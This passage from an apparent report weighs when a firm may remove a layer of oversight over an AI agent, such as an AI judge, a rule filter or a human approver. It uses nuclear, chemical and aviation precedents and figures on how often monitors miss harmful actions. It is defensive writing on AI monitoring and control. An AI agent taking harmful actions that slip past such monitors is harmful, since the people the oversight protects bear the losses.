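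At Boeing, two layers weakened over overlapping periods. The company had already begun to reduce inspections when about 6,000 union members left between 2019 and 2021. Work by less experienced mechanics is likely to contain more defects, which makes each remaining inspection more valuable. A reviewer who, before the departures, had estimated the loss from removing an inspection would have used a defect rate that was too low.

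Suppose a firm relies on two layers to check an AI agent, Claude Opus and a rule filter. Each year, cost-cutting has a 10% chance of removing a given layer for that year while the agent keeps running. Both layers are missing in 1% of years if different managers decide about each one independently, but in 10% if a single budget decision covers both. The probabilities and the 200 yearly demands are invented, and the miss rates come from Yang's test.

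| Layers running | Misses a year | Chance with separate decisions | Chance with one shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 | 81% | 90% |
| Opus only | 21.1 | 9% | 0% |
| Rule filter only | 26.8 | 9% | 0% |
| Neither | 200 | 1% | 10% |
| **Average misses a year** | | **8.3** | **22.3** |

Each layer has the same chance of being removed in both versions, but the shared decision causes an average of 14 more misses a year. At the invented $100,000 per miss, that costs $1.4 million a year. Yang's finding that the layers' misses are nearly unrelated doesn't change this result, because it applies to layers that are running.

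A budget cut is more likely to weaken layers than to remove them all. A firm might stop updating the filter's rules, switch to a less capable judge and leave two reviewer posts vacant to meet one savings target. Each change could look harmless by itself, so the firm has to test the stack with all three changes in place.

The Columbia board recommended that NASA headquarters, rather than the Shuttle programme, fund a technical authority to oversee safety, and that this authority have no responsibility for the Shuttle's schedule or costs. An AI firm could similarly put at least one layer of oversight under a manager who isn't responsible for the agent's output or running costs. That would protect the layer from a savings target in the product team, but not from a cut across the whole firm.

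## Rules for deciding whether a safeguard may be removed

Chemical plants and US nuclear reactors have written procedures for deciding which safeguards they need. The chemical industry's method determines which safeguards can be credited with reducing risk. Two procedures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limit how much risk a change may add and how far a plant may relax its care of less important equipment.

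### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) in the 1990s as a quick way to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes it as a simplified method that uses cautious rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. The analyst chooses one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails.

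Only an *independent protection layer* counts in the multiplication. *LOPA*, an article in AIChE's magazine CEP, sets three tests for such a layer. It must prevent the accident when it works as designed. It must not depend on the original cause or on parts of another layer. It must be auditable, meaning someone can check whether it works.

Suppose a fuel tank overflows because the gauge that controls filling has stuck. All the figures in this example are invented.

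| Step | Estimate | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks during filling | Once in 10 years | 0.1 |
| Alarm that reads the same gauge | No credit, because it is not independent | 0.1 |
| Worker who should walk past but keeps no record | No credit, because nobody can audit it | 0.1 |
| Separate switch that closes the valve | Fails 1 time in 100 | 0.001 |
| Spilled fuel ignites | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |
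| Someone is close enough to die | 1 in 2 | 0.00005 |

The last two rows are *conditional modifiers*, which AIChE defines as probabilities that generally apply after a release has begun. They are not safeguards.

If the company tolerates a risk of 1 death in 100,000 years from this scenario, the calculated risk of 5 in 100,000 is five times too high. Adding another independent layer that fails 1 time in 10 would reduce it to 0.5 in 100,000. An analyst who had also assumed that the alarm and the worker would each stop nine in ten overflows would have calculated 0.05 in 100,000 without the new layer. The company would then have thought it had 20 times the protection it needed.

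The analyst tests a removal by repeating the calculation without that layer. With the new layer in place, removing the valve switch would raise the risk to 50 in 100,000, so the switch has to stay.

### A cautious rule that can mislead a reviewer

LOPA gives a layer either full credit or none, which suits AI judges poorly. Haiku and Opus often missed the same actions in Yang's test, so Haiku would get no credit when used alongside Opus. For the hypothetical 200 harmful attempts a year, LOPA would then predict 21.1 misses by both judges, while Yang's data imply 10.4.

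Giving Haiku no credit is cautious when a firm is checking whether its stack is strong enough, but risky when it is deciding whether to remove Haiku. The calculated risk would stay at 21.1 after the removal, even though removing Haiku would add 10.7 misses a year. A firm can use LOPA to design a stack, but it needs measured joint misses to decide on a removal.

LOPA's other requirements are easier to apply to AI oversight. AIChE's core attributes for a protection layer include access security and management of change. An AI judge has poor access security if the agent can edit its settings, and poor management of change if the provider can replace the underlying model without the firm noticing. A firm can check both without any test data.

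AIChE also warns about lowering a risk estimate because the danger exists only part of the time. It allows the reduction only if the plant reliably finds and corrects hidden faults before the dangerous period starts. Suppose an agent has access to the live database for one week in every 13. The firm would be wrong to divide its yearly risk by 13 if a fault could go unnoticed until that week. For example, a record that wrongly lists the live database as a test copy could remain in place for months and then mislead the agent as soon as it gets access.

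### Regulatory Guide 1.174

A US reactor's licence commits its owner to particular equipment and procedures. Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how an owner can justify changing them. A change should satisfy five principles:

1. It meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
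3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

Only the fourth principle has numerical limits. The change must meet the limits for both the yearly frequency of reactor core damage and the frequency of a *large early release*, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

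| Added core damage, per reactor-year | Added large early releases, per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases |
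| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC treats these boundaries as approximate. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000, and removing a backup pump would add 0.4 in 100,000. The change falls in the middle row, and the new total of 5.4 in 100,000 is well below the limit. But the owner could make the same argument for 12 such changes and reach 9.8 in 100,000, almost double the original risk. The NRC therefore expects owners to track the cumulative effect.

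An owner who proposes several changes together has to assess them individually and as a group. The owner also shouldn't justify an increase in risk from likely events by reducing the risk from unlikely ones. An AI firm would break that rule if it dropped a check on everyday mistakes and claimed that a better defence against rare attacks made up for it.

The nuclear limits don't apply to AI misses, so a firm would have to set its own. Suppose it lets each change add at most 2.5 misses a year. Removing any one of the three Anthropic judges from Yang's stack of four would add between 0 and 2.1 misses a year, which is within the limit, but removing any two together would add between 2.9 and 4.6, which is over it.

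For the second principle, the NRC lists seven considerations, including balance among the layers, defences against common-cause failures and human error, and not relying too heavily on procedures in place of equipment. A firm would be replacing equipment with a procedure if it removed a technical block on deletions and told its reviewers to watch for them instead.

The owner must justify removing a safeguard and should also consider why it was originally required. This guards against removing a check merely because nobody remembers what it was for.

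### Relaxing care without removing equipment

Nuclear regulations require extra testing, documentation and quality control for much of a plant's equipment. The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.69, adopted in 2004, lets owners relax this *special treatment* for equipment that contributes little to safety. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, received permission in 1997 to reduce quality assurance for such equipment. It saved less than expected because replacement parts still had to meet other special requirements, such as earthquake standards. The NRC granted the plant a wider exemption in 2001 and then wrote the industry-wide rule.

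The rule adds a judgement of importance to the older division between safety-related equipment and the rest.

| | Safety-related under the older rules | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | Keeps its special treatment | Keeps any special treatment, and the owner must confirm that it performs as the risk analysis assumes |
| **Low importance** | Gets lighter requirements but must still work | Loses any special treatment |

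The rule does not let an owner remove equipment that the plant's design requires. An AI firm could likewise keep a layer that seems unimportant but test it less often, for example by running seeded tests every three months instead of every month. This would save money and keep the layer working.

Analysts begin the classification with importance measures. They usually treat a component as important if its risk achievement worth exceeds 2 or its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005. For an event in which several components fail from a shared cause, the cut-off for risk achievement worth is 20.

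As an illustration only, the risk achievement worth when paired with Opus was 2.03 for Haiku (59/29) and about 8.4 for the rule filter. Both would count as important, but Haiku is so close to the cut-off that one more joint miss would put it below. The Fussell-Vesely cut-off can't separate them, since both score 1. These cut-offs suit plants with thousands of components, not stacks with two or three layers.

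Under the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, a safety-related component is rated as low importance only if the risk analysis, a defence-in-depth review and a panel of experienced staff all support that rating. The panel can raise a low rating, but it can't lower a high one that came from the defence-in-depth review or the main analysis of faults inside the plant.

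The guideline also treats internal faults, fires, earthquakes, other external events and shutdowns as separate sources of risk, because a combined score can hide a component that matters for only one of them. An AI firm could likewise give each layer separate scores for accidental deletions, data leaks and deliberate attacks.

### Rationalists and structuralists

These procedures combine two views of why a plant should have several layers. In a 1999 paper, J. N. Sorensen and three colleagues connected with the NRC's reactor-safety committee called them rationalist and structuralist. A rationalist uses a risk model, including its uncertainties, to find where protection is too weak, and keeps a layer only if that analysis shows a need for it. A structuralist asks what would happen if a barrier failed and requires another behind it, whatever the model predicts, because the model may be wrong.

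The best argument for rationalism is that a risk model can reveal gaps as well as waste. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that risk analyses found that some equipment under the strictest rules had little significance and some equipment outside them was important. A structural rule such as "always use two layers" has a similar weakness, since it accepts both Opus with Haiku, which misses 10.4 harmful actions a year, and Opus with the rule filter, which misses 2.5. One can also always ask what happens if the last barrier fails, so the rule gives no natural point at which to stop adding barriers, and each one adds to the cost.

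Structuralists can reply that a model leaves out the failures nobody has thought of. The NRC calls this *completeness uncertainty* and says its size is difficult or impossible to determine. Suppose a firm's test set omits a kind of harmful action that makes up 2% of its 200 yearly demands and that only the human approver ever notices. If the approver stops half of these actions, that prevents two losses a year, worth $200,000 at the invented figure of $100,000 per loss. The test would still record no unique catches for the approver. Running more cases of the same kinds would make the firm more confident, wrongly, that the approver catches nothing the other safeguards miss.

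The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, let plants drop any measure that isn't needed for adequate protection and costs more than its safety benefit justifies. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. NASA, by contrast, had treated the Shuttle's maturity as a reason for fewer inspections.

Frequent model changes and adaptive attackers make the structuralist argument stronger for AI than for reactors, but AI layers are also much easier to test, which supports the rationalist one. A sensible compromise is to require at least two different kinds of layer for any action that could cause severe, irreversible harm, and to judge all other layers by their measured value. Under this rule, the filter beside Opus would stay, but Haiku would stay only if its measured value justified keeping it.

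### A removal file for an AI layer

A firm can turn these principles into a short document that it must complete before removing a layer. Suppose it runs Haiku, Opus and Claude Sonnet and wants to drop Sonnet, which costs $60,000 a year. The table uses the invented figure of $50,000 per miss from the first examples and counts "review" verdicts as misses.

| Entry | Contents for Sonnet |
|---|---|
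| Original purpose | The harm that led the firm to add Sonnet, and whether the agent can still cause it |
| Joint misses | 32 of 560 with Sonnet and 35 without it, or 1.1 more losses a year, worth $54,000 (95% range $11,000 to $157,000) |
| Group removal | 29 catches lost if Haiku goes too, or 10.4 a year |
| Tail estimate | Sonnet covers its cost if 1 miss in 17,000 costs $100 million |
| Monitoring period | One year of seeded tests, with Sonnet rerun on every known miss |
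| Conditions for restoring | More than 224 harmful attempts a year, a new model behind Haiku or Opus, or two real misses in a year that Sonnet would have stopped |
| Decision-maker | A named person who is not responsible for the agent's output or running costs |

The range shows that three unique catches are too few to justify removing Sonnet just because $54,000 is less than $60,000. The tail estimate further weakens the case for removal. Without Sonnet, the firm would have 12.5 misses a year, so a 1 in 17,000 chance of disaster per miss means one disaster in about 1,300 years. If managers think a $100 million loss is likelier than that, and Sonnet is as good at preventing it as at preventing ordinary losses, removing Sonnet is a mistake. The same $60,000 might still prevent more harm elsewhere, so the file should also include a comparison of Sonnet with the best alternative.

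Monitoring must be able to detect a mistake. The NRC wants it to detect worsening performance before safety suffers, and prefers a slower, phased introduction when the analysis is uncertain. Even if the estimate of 1.1 unique catches a year is right, running Sonnet in the background for three months would have a 76% chance of producing none. A set of 1,000 seeded actions resembling real demands would produce about five unique catches, so the file relies on seeds. The firm could also start by removing Sonnet only from low-risk work.

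The conditions for restoring Sonnet come from the assumptions behind removing it. The first is more than 224 harmful attempts a year, because above that number Sonnet covers its cost at the measured rate of unique catches. The second is a new model, because the data on how often the safeguards miss the same attempt would then be out of date. The named person needs the power to restore Sonnet without asking for a new budget.

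Such a file would be excessive for a check on routine emails. When the risk is small and reversible, recording the joint misses and a condition for restoring the layer is probably enough.

### What AI law and developers' policies require

US state laws regulate changes to a developer's published safety framework more than the removal of individual safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to review it every year. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also face a civil penalty for failing to follow its framework.

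New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also makes large developers publish material changes to their frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a safeguard described in a framework is no longer running, which might not be clear from a published justification.

These duties leave much uncovered. If a developer promises only "monitoring" in its framework, it could drop one of three monitors without changing the framework. Developers also have a reason to keep their promises vague, because they can be penalized for breaking specific ones. SB 53 requires a justification but not joint miss data or a condition for restoring the safeguard. A firm that only deploys an agent, like the one in the running example, usually falls outside these laws.

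Some developers' policies have described when they might lower their safeguards. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception.

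These clauses concern how much a developer adds to the world's total risk, so they don't help the developer decide which of its own safeguards is redundant. They also differ from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which doesn't treat weak protection at one plant as a reason to reduce protection at another.

### Whether a number makes a layer easier to cut

A firm that has always required two approvals may never ask what the second one is worth. Once an analyst values it at $54,000, anyone can compare that figure with the second approver's $60,000 salary. The person who wants to remove the approval may also choose the assumptions behind the estimate, and reasons for keeping it that don't fit into the calculation can start to look like excuses.

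Owners of US nuclear plants can already make some changes without NRC approval if these cause no more than a minimal increase in risk. In July 2026, the NRC proposed in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* to let owners use numerical risk results to show this. An owner could approve a change that raised the frequency of core damage by less than 5 in 10 million per year and the frequency of large early releases by less than 5 in 100 million per year, provided that total risk stayed within limits. The change would still have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

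The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but found that the draft guidance explained the numerical test in detail while giving owners little help in judging whether enough defence in depth remained. NRC staff currently check that judgement when they review applications under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the proposal, owners would make it alone, so the committee recommended that early NRC audits concentrate on it. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the same presidential order.

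The danger raised in the objection is therefore real, but leaving a layer unvalued doesn't protect it. NASA and Boeing cut thousands of inspections with poor evidence of what those inspections caught, and an estimate of their value would at least have given opponents a basis for argument. Measurement can also give a reason to keep a layer such as the rule filter, which is worth far more beside Opus than you would expect from its miss rate alone.

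The Nuclear Energy Institute's one-way rule protects safeguards better than avoiding numbers does. A high score from the main risk analysis protects a component even if the panel disagrees, but the defence-in-depth review and the panel must both confirm a low score. An AI firm could likewise keep any layer with a high measured value, but never remove one because of a low value alone. The rule works only if the people who can refuse a removal don't report to the manager who wants the savings.
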